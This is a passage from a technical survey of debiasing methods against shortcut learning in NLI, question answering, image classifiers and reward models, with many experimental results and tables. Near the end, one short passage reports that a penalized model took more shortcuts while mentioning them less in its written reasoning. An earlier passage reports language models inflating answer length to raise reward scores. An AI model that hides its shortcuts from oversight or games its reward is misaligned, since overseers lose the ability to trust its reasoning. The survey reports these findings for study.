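PAWS shows a similar pattern. As reported above, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-paraphrases from 9.8% to 49.9% and lowered it on paraphrases from 96.9% to 71.0%. Random switching would have raised accuracy on non-paraphrases to about 34%, so part of the gain is again real. If 31% of the test pairs are paraphrases, as in the Quora part of PAWS as a whole, overall accuracy rose from about 37% to 56%, still below the 69% that a model would score by never answering "paraphrase".

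Both challenge sets are prone to this problem because, in each, nearly all the difficult examples have the same label. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and found that it scored 99.8% on the entailed half of HANS and 56.5% on the non-entailed half. They then built a test from MNLI by grouping examples by their representations in a trained model and selecting those whose label was in the minority within their group. On this test, the same model scored 51.4% on entailment, 75.5% on neutral and 77.8% on contradiction. All three labels leave room for improvement, so a model gains less by favouring one.

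### Random seeds and tuning on the test set

Accuracy on HANS varies much more between random seeds than accuracy on MNLI. Mendelson and Belinkov looked only at the non-entailed cases that reuse the premise's words in any order. Their standard BERT averaged 38.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. With that much variation, single runs of two identical methods could easily differ by 20 points.

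Averaged over several runs, some of the gains are convincing and others are doubtful. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on these cases by 14.3 points, but the standard error of the difference is about 10.5. Debiased focal loss with TinyBERT as the bias model raised it by 36.4 points, more than four times the standard error. The 30-point gain in Sanh and colleagues' experiments is more than eight times its standard error, so chance variation between seeds can't explain it.

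Another problem is that Clark and colleagues tuned learned-mixin's entropy penalty on the test set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trace this practice to earlier work on visual question answering. In their comparison, learned-mixin gained 2.1 points on HANS without the penalty and 4.3 with it.

To make the comparison fair, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also used HANS to choose the exponent of debiased focal loss from five values, which raised its gain from 7.4 to 10.1 points. Judging by the variation between runs, picking the best of five equally good settings would add only about 0.8 points by luck. Most of the extra 2.7 points therefore probably comes from fitting the strength of debiasing to HANS, which a user can't do without data that contradict the shortcut. The other 7.4 points needed no tuning.

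A test built in a predictable way can inflate a method's score even without tuning. On VQA-CP, where typical answers differ between training and test, a model could do better by avoiding the most common training answer, without making better use of the image. The same model would do worse on data where that answer is still common, so VQA-CP results need to appear alongside results on the ordinary split.

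Settings chosen for one shortcut may also work poorly for others. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on SQuAD and debiased it against six shortcuts, one at a time. They tuned the settings on only one shortcut, the tendency of answers to appear near words from the question. With learned-mixin, average F1 on three other question-answering datasets fell by 1.3 points for that shortcut and by 3.6 to 8.2 points for the other five. Confidence regularisation also did best on the shortcut used for tuning, although its results varied less.

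### The shortcut can remain inside the model

A model can stop following a shortcut and still represent it, as the discussion of erasure showed. Mendelson and Belinkov tested for this with linear classifiers, called probes. One probe had to detect whether every word in the hypothesis occurs in the premise, another whether the hypothesis is a run of adjacent words from the premise, and a third whether the hypothesis contains a negative word. Half of each probe's examples had the property, so guessing would score 50%.

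Their compression score can be expressed in bits. Without a probe, sending the yes-or-no labels of 18,542 examples takes 18,542 bits. A probe that predicts the labels well after seeing few examples reduces that number, and the score is the original number divided by the reduced one. A score of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits and a score of 4.8 to about 3,900.

The table shows their results for word overlap in MNLI, with BERT as the main model.

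| Training | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, non-entailed overlap cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pre-training only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Standard training on MNLI | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

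These debiased models rely less on word overlap but represent it more clearly. The trend across debiasing methods is less certain than the difference between debiased and standard training. The correlation between robustness and compression ranges from −0.26 to 0.76 across the seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. Each combination has only six to eight models, and none of the correlations is significant at the 5% level on its own.

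Models that become more robust do not always represent the shortcut more clearly. On SNLI, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on the HANS cases from 48.4% to 62.0% while lowering the compression score for word overlap from 4.6 to 4.2. On MNLI, some models represented negation slightly more clearly without becoming more robust on the hard examples.

Probing also can't show what a model uses to make its predictions. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) raises this objection and studies behaviour instead. For example, a debiased model may recognise overlap and correctly ignore it. The practical concern is that if someone later fine-tunes the model on data with the same shortcut, the information is already there to use.

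### Switching to another shortcut

A challenge set for one shortcut can't detect a model's reliance on another. Ravichander and colleagues built six tasks in which they controlled two shortcuts and the genuine rule. They debiased BERT against the first shortcut and treated the second as unknown.

In the lexical task, the model had to recognise synonyms and antonyms in sentence pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness." The known shortcut was replacing "hate" with "like" or "love", which gave away the label. The hidden shortcut was the opening phrase, which was the same in both sentences for synonyms and different for antonyms. The other tasks used logical statements, ambiguous pronouns or sequences of numbers.

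They then measured how often the model's predictions agreed with each shortcut. A model that ignores a shortcut agrees with it about half the time. Product of experts and reweighting brought agreement with the known shortcut down to between 47% and 50% on every task, from at least 85% under standard training. Agreement with the hidden one rose:

| Task | Standard training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
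|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 53% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Compare two sums | 61% | 90% | 63% | 56% |
| Test sums for divisibility | 69% | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Logical statements | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% |

Once the bias model accounts for the first shortcut, the main model has to reduce its remaining errors some other way, and the second shortcut is often easier to learn than the task. On the divisibility and pronoun tasks, all the models scored about 50% when neither shortcut was present, so they had not learned the genuine rule, and debiasing had only changed which shortcut they followed.

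Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent, but confidence regularisation lowered agreement with the hidden shortcut on three of the six tasks. It sometimes left more of the known shortcut in place, though, and agreement with that shortcut was still 68% on the pronoun task.

Removing the hidden shortcut from the data did not make the hard tasks learnable. On the pronoun task, accuracy on examples without a shortcut stayed between 50% and 53% with every method. On the task of comparing two numbers, product of experts raised this accuracy from 86.7% to 95.2%. Debiasing can thus help a model learn a rule only if the model is already capable of learning it.

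These experiments use artificial shortcuts and a bias signal that precisely identifies the known shortcut. The effect looks smaller on real data. Mikula and colleagues measured how debiasing against one shortcut in SQuAD changed a model's reliance on the others. Where each method worked best on its target, reliance on the other shortcuts rose by an average of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Individual changes with learned-mixin reached 3 points.

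Two known shortcuts in MNLI can be used to test whether protection against one carries over to the other. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT only against the hypothesis-only shortcut, accuracy on the hard examples rose by up to 1.7 points, but accuracy on HANS, which tests reliance on word overlap, fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. That drop is within the variation between runs, so it suggests that the protection didn't carry over, not that the model relied more on overlap. Debiasing against both shortcuts with product of experts raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the hard examples and 6.2 on HANS, but this solves the problem only for shortcuts that someone has already identified.

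### Transfer to other datasets

If debiased training makes a model better at the task, it should also help on datasets not built around the shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve other datasets. Both of their methods, debiased focal loss and product of experts, improved accuracy on ten of them, by an average of 1.2 and 1.1 points respectively. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly on the other two, the matched and mismatched parts of MNLI, which have shortcuts similar to SNLI's.

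These gains are much smaller than those on the challenge sets, and they depended on tuning. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used each dataset's development data to choose the strength of debiasing for that dataset, because the datasets differ in how much of the shortcut they contain. The results therefore apply to someone who already has labelled examples from the new setting.

Sanh and colleagues repeated six of the tests with TinyBERT as the bias model. The table gives the change in accuracy after product-of-experts training, in percentage points.

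| Test set | Hypothesis-only bias model, tuned for each test (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| SciTail (science questions) | +3.8 | +4.4 |
| SPR (semantic roles) | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| DPR (ambiguous pronouns) | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| FN+ (paraphrased words) | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| AddOne (added adjectives) | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | +0.6 | −6.1 |

Both papers report substantial gains on SciTail and SPR and almost none on DPR and FN+. With TinyBERT, a drop on the GLUE diagnostic set nearly cancelled the gains elsewhere, so the average improvement was only about 0.3 points. Adding part of the standard training loss reduced that drop to 2.1 points and raised the average improvement to 0.9. TinyBERT sees both sentences, so it may have learned useful information that the main model then lost.

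Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, set a harder test with six question-answering datasets not used in training or tuning. They trained BERT on Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers from Wikipedia, and built four bias models. The first is given only the question word, such as "when", and the second is given no question. The third was trained on the sentence most similar to the question, and the fourth is a small network that is given the whole input.

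At least one bias model answers 64.8% of the training examples correctly, so down-weighting all of those would remove much of the training signal. All four are right on only 23.2%. Wu and colleagues therefore use the smallest of the four bias weights for each example, so that an example keeps its full weight unless every bias model solves it. They also multiply each weight by

1 − (bias model's accuracy / teacher's accuracy)

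where the teacher is a model with standard training. A bias model half as accurate as the teacher has its weights halved, and one that matches the teacher has no effect. The combined weights then soften the teacher's predictions, as in confidence regularisation.

The table shows the change in the percentage of exactly correct answers. The first four rows use confidence regularisation against one shortcut.

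| Debiased against | Natural Questions | Average of six unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Similar sentence | −5.3 | +0.3 |
| Question word | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Missing question | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Small network | −2.8 | +1.5 |
| All four, combined as above | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| All four, averaged in debiased focal loss | +0.7 | +0.4 |

Debiasing against the most common shortcut, the similar sentence, caused the largest loss and the smallest gain. Three of the single-shortcut models transferred almost as well as the combined one, so combining the weights helped here mainly by avoiding the loss on Natural Questions.

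Part of the transfer gain comes from distillation. Wu and colleagues also tested a version that uses the combined weights to reduce each example's loss. It gained 1.7 points on the unseen datasets, but the gain disappeared when they removed the teacher's predictions. Utama and colleagues' experiment with plain distillation on HANS also suggested that distillation itself contributes to the gains. A gain on new data after debiasing therefore doesn't prove that less reliance on shortcuts caused it.

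Mikula and colleagues tested that causal claim more directly. They split SQuAD's validation questions by a feature linked to a shortcut and measured the accuracy gap between the two groups, after allowing for sampling error. Applying confidence regularisation to the shortcut of picking answers near words from the question raised the average F1 score on three other datasets by 2.8 points. But the gap on SQuAD widened from 8.6 to 9.7 points, so the model did better on new data while relying slightly more on the shortcut.

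When used against a preference for short answers, Learned-mixin narrowed the gap between questions with short and long answers from 12.5 to 0.9 points, but it also lowered F1 on Natural Questions by 19.7 points. Accuracy on questions with long answers rose by only 1.4 points, so most of the narrowing came from worse answers to the easier, short-answer questions. People also had a gap of 13.6 points on this split, so a gap near zero was the wrong target. The human gap probably exists because the boundaries of long answers are harder to mark.

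Different datasets may share a shortcut, which would explain how a model can transfer well and still depend on it. Mikula and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large had an average gap of 9.0 points across seven features of SQuAD when trained on TriviaQA, compared with 2.8 when trained on SQuAD itself. Wu and colleagues found a related pattern in RelationExtraction, one of their unseen datasets, where the bias model for similar sentences scored 57.6% and debiasing changed the main model's accuracy by less than a point.

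In Mikula and colleagues' experiments, a stronger pre-trained model helped more than debiasing did. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa-large raised average F1 on the three other datasets from 47.9 to 58.3 and narrowed the average gap on SQuAD from 4.0 to 2.8 points. Confidence regularisation, a debiasing method, raised BERT's F1 by 2.3 points on average across the shortcuts it targeted.

### When the shortcut is rare or has no counterexamples

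Many image benchmarks contain a shortcut in every training example. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Debiasing* that this is unusual outside benchmarks. They call a feature biased if its presence changes the distribution of labels by more than a set threshold, and they count the share of examples with such a feature. At the same threshold, the share was 100% in the benchmarks, 8% in COCO (a large collection of photographs) for the link between gender and skateboards, and 15% in COMPAS (a dataset of scores for how likely convicted offenders are to reoffend) for the link between race and predicted risk.

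LfF, which trains two equal networks together, was tested on versions of coloured MNIST made with different shares. The table shows accuracy on a balanced test set.

| Shortcut in the training data | Standard training | LfF | LfF with modified bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, in every image | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Strong, in few images | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Weak, in few images | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
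| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

LfF helps when the shortcut dominates the data but substantially lowers accuracy otherwise. When few training images contain the shortcut, its bias model learns the digits themselves, and LfF then down-weights the ordinary images that the main model needs. Accuracy also fell on images that contradict the shortcut, including a drop from 85.2% to 58.0% when a strong shortcut was present in only a few training images.

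Kuang and colleagues modify the method by shuffling patches of each image before passing it to the bias model. This destroys the digit's shape but keeps its colour, so the bias model can learn little besides the shortcut. The change removes most of the harm, but standard training is still slightly better on the three datasets with few or no shortcuts.

Results on real datasets are mixed. On CelebA, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1% but lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 80.5%. On MNLI, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0%. Shuffling the words in the bias model's input recovered 2.7 points, still short of standard training. Wu and colleagues saw no such loss when they trained on NewsQA, where all four bias models are right on only 1% of examples, but their methods gained at most half a point on unseen datasets.

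Reif and Schwartz tested the opposite extreme, a dataset with almost no counterexamples. They removed from MNLI's training set the minority-label examples their clustering method had identified, about 21% of the total. RoBERTa-large still scored close to 90% on ordinary MNLI, but its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 50.5% on minority test examples and from 56.5% to 2.9% on the non-entailed half of HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random left accuracy on the minority examples at 71.9%, so the smaller training set did not cause that drop.

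They then applied Utama and colleagues' method for unknown shortcuts to the remaining data. Accuracy on the minority examples was 50.7%, practically unchanged. On QQP, the same procedure raised accuracy from 31.3% to 33.1%, far below the 73.5% the model reached with the full training set. Reweighting can increase the influence of a few counterexamples, but hardly any remained in the data. Putting back a fifth of the removed examples (roughly 16,000 for MNLI) closed about half of the gap without any debiasing.

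## Costs and gains in large language models and reward models

Most of the results so far come from models with well under a billion parameters. A bias model the same size as the main model doubles the compute at any scale, so it adds much more compute when the main model is a large language model. A small bias model adds relatively little. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a main model with 7 billion parameters together with a bias model of 560 million, which adds about 8% to the compute by the pass count.

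The gap in memory between the small and full-size bias models is just as wide. By the arithmetic used above for BERT, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 GB for its parameters, gradients and running averages, which is more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. The small bias model needs another 9 GB, and a full-size one another 112 GB. Caching predictions helps less because large models often train for a single epoch. With one epoch for each model and one pass to store the predictions, training with a full-size bias model takes 2.33 times the compute of standard training, compared with 2 times for joint training.

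The shortcut can also be harder to isolate. In MNLI it is often a word such as "not", but a model that writes out its reasoning can learn to guess the answer from one number in the problem and skip the steps in between. Test-time augmentation works by editing the shortcut in each input, and here it is not obvious what to edit.

### Gradient-aware training for reasoning shortcuts

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look for training examples that teach a shortcut by examining gradients, without a bias model. Their method needs a validation set on which the shortcut does not work. For each training example, it makes two measurements:

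- A is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the average gradient on the validation set. It is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
- R is the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer, as opposed to the reasoning steps before it.

With the settings Cao and colleagues chose, the example's weight is

w = exp(−3S), with S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

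An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.8 keeps 12% of its weight. The method also changes the direction of some gradients. If A is below 0.3, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient, and if R is above 0.5, it halves the part that comes from the answer. Removing the first part helps if the two gradients conflict, but if A is between 0 and 0.3, that part would have improved the model on the validation set.

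The paper is about large language models, but its experiments use a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, smaller than TinyBERT, and three synthetic tasks with 2,000 training examples each. In the arithmetic task, the model decides whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. In the financial task, the right answer depends on profit margin and debt, and the shortcut is revenue. In the causal task, the shortcut is to treat a high correlation as causation. The table shows average accuracy. "Altered problems" are those where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

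| Training | Ordinary problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| LfF | 69.0% | 19.4% |
| Removing examples that harm validation results | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| New weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| New gradient directions only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Both | 92.5% | 87.9% |

These gains depend on an unusual set-up. In the training data, 70% of the labels follow the shortcut rule even where it is wrong, while the validation and test labels always follow the true rule. The accuracy on ordinary problems is therefore not in-distribution accuracy in the sense used so far, and the experiment can't show how much accuracy debiasing loses on data like the training data. The 500 validation examples are the only evidence of which rule is right, yet none of the eleven comparison methods simply trains on them, the obvious alternative.

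Cao and colleagues put the overhead at about 2.5 times standard training. They chose the settings from 80 combinations, and the chosen settings scored only 87.6% and 74.2% in that search, so the results in the table may be somewhat high. The overhead could be quite different for a large model. At 7 billion parameters, the gradient of a single example takes up 28 GB at four bytes per number.

### Reward models and longer answers

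More evidence on large models comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The loss on each pair is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where r is the score. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores, usually by reinforcement learning.

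The best-known shortcut in reward models is to give longer answers higher scores. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so people tend to choose them. In the test data for *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), people chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs. A reward model with standard training was right on 86.8% of those pairs but only 39.3% of the pairs where people chose the shorter answer.

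Reinforcement learning makes this shortcut more harmful, because the language model can raise its score by changing the length of its answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each extra token takes another forward pass whenever someone uses the model. Debiasing a reward model can therefore reduce the compute for each answer by making answers shorter, whereas debiasing a classifier doesn't change the compute for each prediction.

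The bias model can be a predictor that uses only the lengths of the two answers. Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result, which gives σ(d + c), where d is the main model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and c is the same difference for the bias model.

Suppose the length-only predictor gives the longer answer a probability of 0.66, and the main model scores both answers equally. The gradient factor is 0.34 if people chose the longer answer and 0.66 if they chose the shorter one. A pair that contradicts the shortcut therefore has about twice the influence of one that confirms it, compared with 17 times in the earlier NLI example. Since 66% of the pairs have a factor of 0.34 and 34% have a factor of 0.66, their opposing effects on the preference for length cancel out. A mild correction is enough because length alone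 is a fairly weak predictor.

### From product of experts to length-only predictors

Shen and colleagues used a small bias model, a higher learning rate and random input noise to make it learn little besides length, rather than giving it the length directly. It was 66.6% accurate on their preference data, less than a point below the main model. On a test set drawn from the same collection, always choosing the longer answer would be right only about 58% of the time, so the bias model had probably learned part of the real task too. The main model was still slightly more accurate than with standard training. The language model trained with it gave answers about 15% shorter than those from standard training, and human judges preferred them, with a win rate of 57.5% (counting ties as half). The comparison did not match answers for length, but any preference for longer answers among the judges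 would have lowered the method's win rate.

*ODIN* replaces the second model with one extra linear layer, so the reward model produces two scores from the same internal representation. The ranking loss uses the sum of the scores, which is a product of experts in the form above. Additional loss terms push the first score to correlate with length and discourage the second from doing so. Only the second score is used to train the language model.

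*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) first trains a reward model as usual, then trains a small network to predict its scores from the number of tokens alone. Training then alternates between the two, eight steps at a time, and the reward model's loss includes a penalty for any correlation with the network's predictions. Unlike a fixed penalty per token, the network can fit a curve. The reward model's scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. Training the small network itself takes little compute, but each of its steps still needs a forward pass through the reward model, which takes about a third of the compute of a normal reward-model training step.

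Both methods lose accuracy where the shortcut works and gain it where the shortcut fails:

| Method and main model | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN*, Vicuna-7B | 86.8% → 82.4% | 39.3% → 45.4% | 63.1% → 63.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% → 73.6% | 56.9% → 65.7% | 68.8% → 69.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma2-9B | 80.9% → 69.1% | 47.6% → 66.4% | 64.2% → 67.7% |

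The last column weights the two kinds of pair equally, and accuracy there rises in every row. The small drop in overall accuracy for two of the models therefore occurs because people chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one.

*ODIN* also shows that a near-zero correlation between score and length can be misleading. It lowered one measure of rank correlation between the two from 0.42 to 0.01, but the reward model was still wrong on more than half of the pairs where people chose the shorter answer. The correlation covers answers to all prompts together, while each pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

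### Classifiers and directions inside the reward model

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a two-layer classifier to an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The classifier is trained to predict which answer is longer from the reward model's internal representation, while the reward model is trained to make that prediction difficult. As in the earlier attempts at erasure, this removed only part of the shortcut, lowering the correlation between score and length from 0.533 to 0.468.

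The language model trained with this reward model averaged 66.2% accuracy on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. About three quarters of the gain came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9% and most of the other reward models tested also brought large gains. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was 0.9 points. In the paper's rerun of Shen and colleagues' product of experts, the method gained 0.3 points on this language model and 2.2 on another.

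Li and colleagues also tested formatting shortcuts by adding pairs in which an answer with bold text or a list was labelled better than an otherwise identical plain one. Although these pairs made up only about 2% of the data, the standard reward model chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Their method brought both figures to about 51%. Deleting the added pairs reduced the shortcut about as well, but the resulting model averaged 78.4% on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 84.5% for standard training and 88.7% for their method. Deleting so few pairs is unlikely to remove much useful information, so part of the drop may be random variation between runs.

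Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared correct maths answers averaging 171 words with padded versions averaging 477. An older reward model scored the padded answers too high. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to avoid a preference for length, scored them too low and sometimes rated a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

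Fein and colleagues' method requires no retraining. They average the reward model's internal representations of long answers and of short ones, and use the difference between the two averages as the direction for length. They then remove the component along that direction from each new answer's representation before scoring the answer. The reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 0.8 points. They tested statistically only whether the loss was smaller than five points, a lenient standard. The same technique failed for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones.

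The next table compares the methods. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's answers to a reference model's if both were the same length.

| Source | Addition to the reward model | Accuracy on preference data | Answer quality at equal length | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 560-million-parameter bias model | 66.9% → 67.5% | not measured | about −15% |
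| *ODIN* | one linear layer | 70.1% → 69.2% | people preferred its answers at all three lengths tested | matched for the comparison |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | small network that sees only length | 70.1% → 69.8% | win rate 58.6% → 62.2% | −31% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma2-9B | the same | 66.4% → 67.3% | win rate 57.4% → 59.5% | −29% |
| Li and colleagues | two-layer classifier | 84.5% → 88.7% (formatting test) | judges preferred its answers more often | −10% |
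| Fein and colleagues | one direction, no retraining | 70.1% → 69.3% | win rate up for four of five reward models | not reported |

The additions are tiny compared with the reward model, except in Shen and colleagues' method, which still needs only modest extra compute. The accuracy losses are at most about a point, much smaller than many of the losses on MNLI, probably because length is a weaker predictor than word overlap and is easy to measure exactly.

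### Side effects on the language model

A reward model can pass all of these tests and still harm the language model trained with it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens and left accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, unchanged. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither change occurred in training without the penalty. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt add words, so a model penalized for length drops them.

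This is the reward-model version of the switch to a hidden shortcut in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can rule out such a switch, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test data, and differ only in the language model that training starts from. In one case the correction succeeds cleanly, and in another it improves the answers but strengthens a different shortcut. In the other two the answers get worse, either because another shortcut takes over or because the correction goes too far.

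Detecting the difference requires training a language model with the corrected reward, or at least using the reward to choose among many of its answers, and then measuring other traits such as confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models, which could easily take more compute than the correction. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded without side effects.

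The strength of the correction can determine whether answers become shorter or longer. In one experiment, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) subtracts a fitted length curve from the score used as the reward. Without the correction, answers became 35% shorter during training because the reward favoured short ones. At two intermediate strengths, answers became 4% shorter and 13% longer. At full strength, they became 34% longer, reaching the limit set for training. Full correction also gave the highest accuracy for most of the run, so the best setting depends on whether the gain in accuracy is worth the longer answers.

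Google described a similar measurement problem with a different method in its October 2026 account of a training run for Gemini 4 Argon. Penalizing shortcuts in the model's written reasoning made the model discuss them less often, but it took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

### Large vision-language models

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measured how accuracy differs between groups in models that take both images and text. The groups were mostly people defined by gender, race, age or skin type. Shortcuts can cause such differences, but there are also other causes. "Without harm" means that no group may do worse than under standard training. The benchmark took more than 10,000 GPU hours, partly because Tan and colleagues tuned standard training as carefully as the alternatives.

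Most of the 13 methods used to train ordinary image classifiers on seven datasets did not reliably beat standard training. RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images, improved accuracy for every group on all seven datasets, while no other method did so on more than four. But RandAugment narrowed the gap between groups on only two datasets, so it mainly made the classifier better for everyone. Many methods did well on Waterbirds but poorly on the datasets with groups of people. For example, last-layer retraining raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 89.8% but lowered it on the face dataset FairFace from 66.8% to 63.2%. Results on Waterbirds may therefore make debiasing look easier than it usually is.

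Tan and colleagues tested the large vision-language models by asking them questions about the images, without further training. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was 92.4% accurate on Waterbirds, well above the classifier with standard training. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, it scored 68.8%, compared with 86.6% for the classifier. Larger models did not consistently have smaller gaps between groups. Across five datasets, the average gap for Qwen2.5-VL was 2.9 points with 7 billion parameters, 7.7 with 32 billion and 3.4 with 72 billion.

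These results don't show how debiased training would affect compute, accuracy or robustness in such models. No one appears to have directly measured training with a separate bias model for large vision-language models, or for language models with tens of billions of parameters. We can estimate the compute at that scale from the number of passes, but the change in accuracy is unknown.

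## How to weigh the costs against the gains

A debiasing method usually lowers a model's accuracy on one test and raises it on another, and those two numbers alone aren't enough to decide whether to use the method. Researchers judge such results by several rules, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Four rules for judging a result

Utama and colleagues want debiased training to preserve in-distribution accuracy. They argue that a model that has learned to reason better should still get the unambiguous examples right, even those that contain the shortcut. They also point out that the original test data cover more kinds of inference than a challenge set, so lower accuracy on the original data may reveal damage that the challenge set can't detect.

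This rule favours models that keep the shortcut, since even a perfect model that ignores the shortcut may score lower in distribution. Their own method breaks the rule on QQP. Choosing settings by in-distribution accuracy can also be worse than choosing them at random. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues selected a JTT model this way for Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 44.5%, below the 49.6% average of all the settings they tried.

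A looser version of the rule allows a limited loss of accuracy. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which deals with inputs altered to fool a model, lets the user set a limit on how much accuracy can be lost and then looks for the most robust settings within it. The user still has to decide what that limit should be.

Clark and colleagues call the fall in accuracy "unsurprising", and He and colleagues call it "expected", because the removed cue was helpful on the original data. This is a good reason to accept the unavoidable part of a loss. But it would explain a loss of 0.2 points as well as one of 15.9, so it can't show whether a method loses more accuracy than it has to. Clark and colleagues say an ideal method would block the shortcut and still make the model solve, by other means, the examples where the shortcut works.

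Maximising worst-group accuracy guards against failures that an average hides, but it ignores accuracy on all the other groups. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) compares two ways of balancing the groups in Waterbirds. Deleting images until the groups were equal in size gave 86.5% accuracy on the worst group and 87.3% on average. Reweighting gave 86.1% and 95.1%. Someone choosing by worst-group accuracy alone would pick deletion, giving up almost eight points of average accuracy for a worst-group gain smaller than the variation between runs.

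Tan and colleagues require that no group do worse than under standard training. They justify this rule partly by medical ethics, since making one group's diagnoses worse to close a gap would violate the duty to do no harm. But if the groups are defined by the shortcut, the rule can reject most methods that work. In Sanh and colleagues' experiments, product of experts lowered accuracy on the entailed half of HANS, so it would fail the rule however much accuracy improved on the other half. A method can also pass on validation data and then fail in testing. Last-layer retraining passed on all seven of Tan and colleagues' datasets in validation but on only two in testing.

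### The break-even share

None of these rules takes into account how often the shortcut fails on the inputs a model will actually receive. Suppose a share s of those inputs resembles the challenge set and the rest resembles the original benchmark. If debiasing gains G points on the challenge set and loses L points on the benchmark, overall accuracy changes by

s × G − (1 − s) × L

This is positive when

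s > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the break-even share. As an illustration, the table shows this share, calculated from Clark and colleagues' results. The SQuAD rows use F1 instead of accuracy, and the recurrent model is older and weaker than BERT.

| Main model and tests | Method | L | G | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI and HANS | Reweighting | 0.70 | 6.79 | 9% |
| | Product of experts | 1.27 | 5.52 | 19% |
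| Recurrent model, MNLI and HANS | Reweighting | 1.70 | 2.27 | 43% |
| | Product of experts | 2.10 | 3.11 | 40% |
| BiDAF, SQuAD and Adversarial SQuAD | Product of experts | 1.98 | 4.63 | 30% |
| | Learned-mixin with penalty | 4.67 | 9.30 | 33% |

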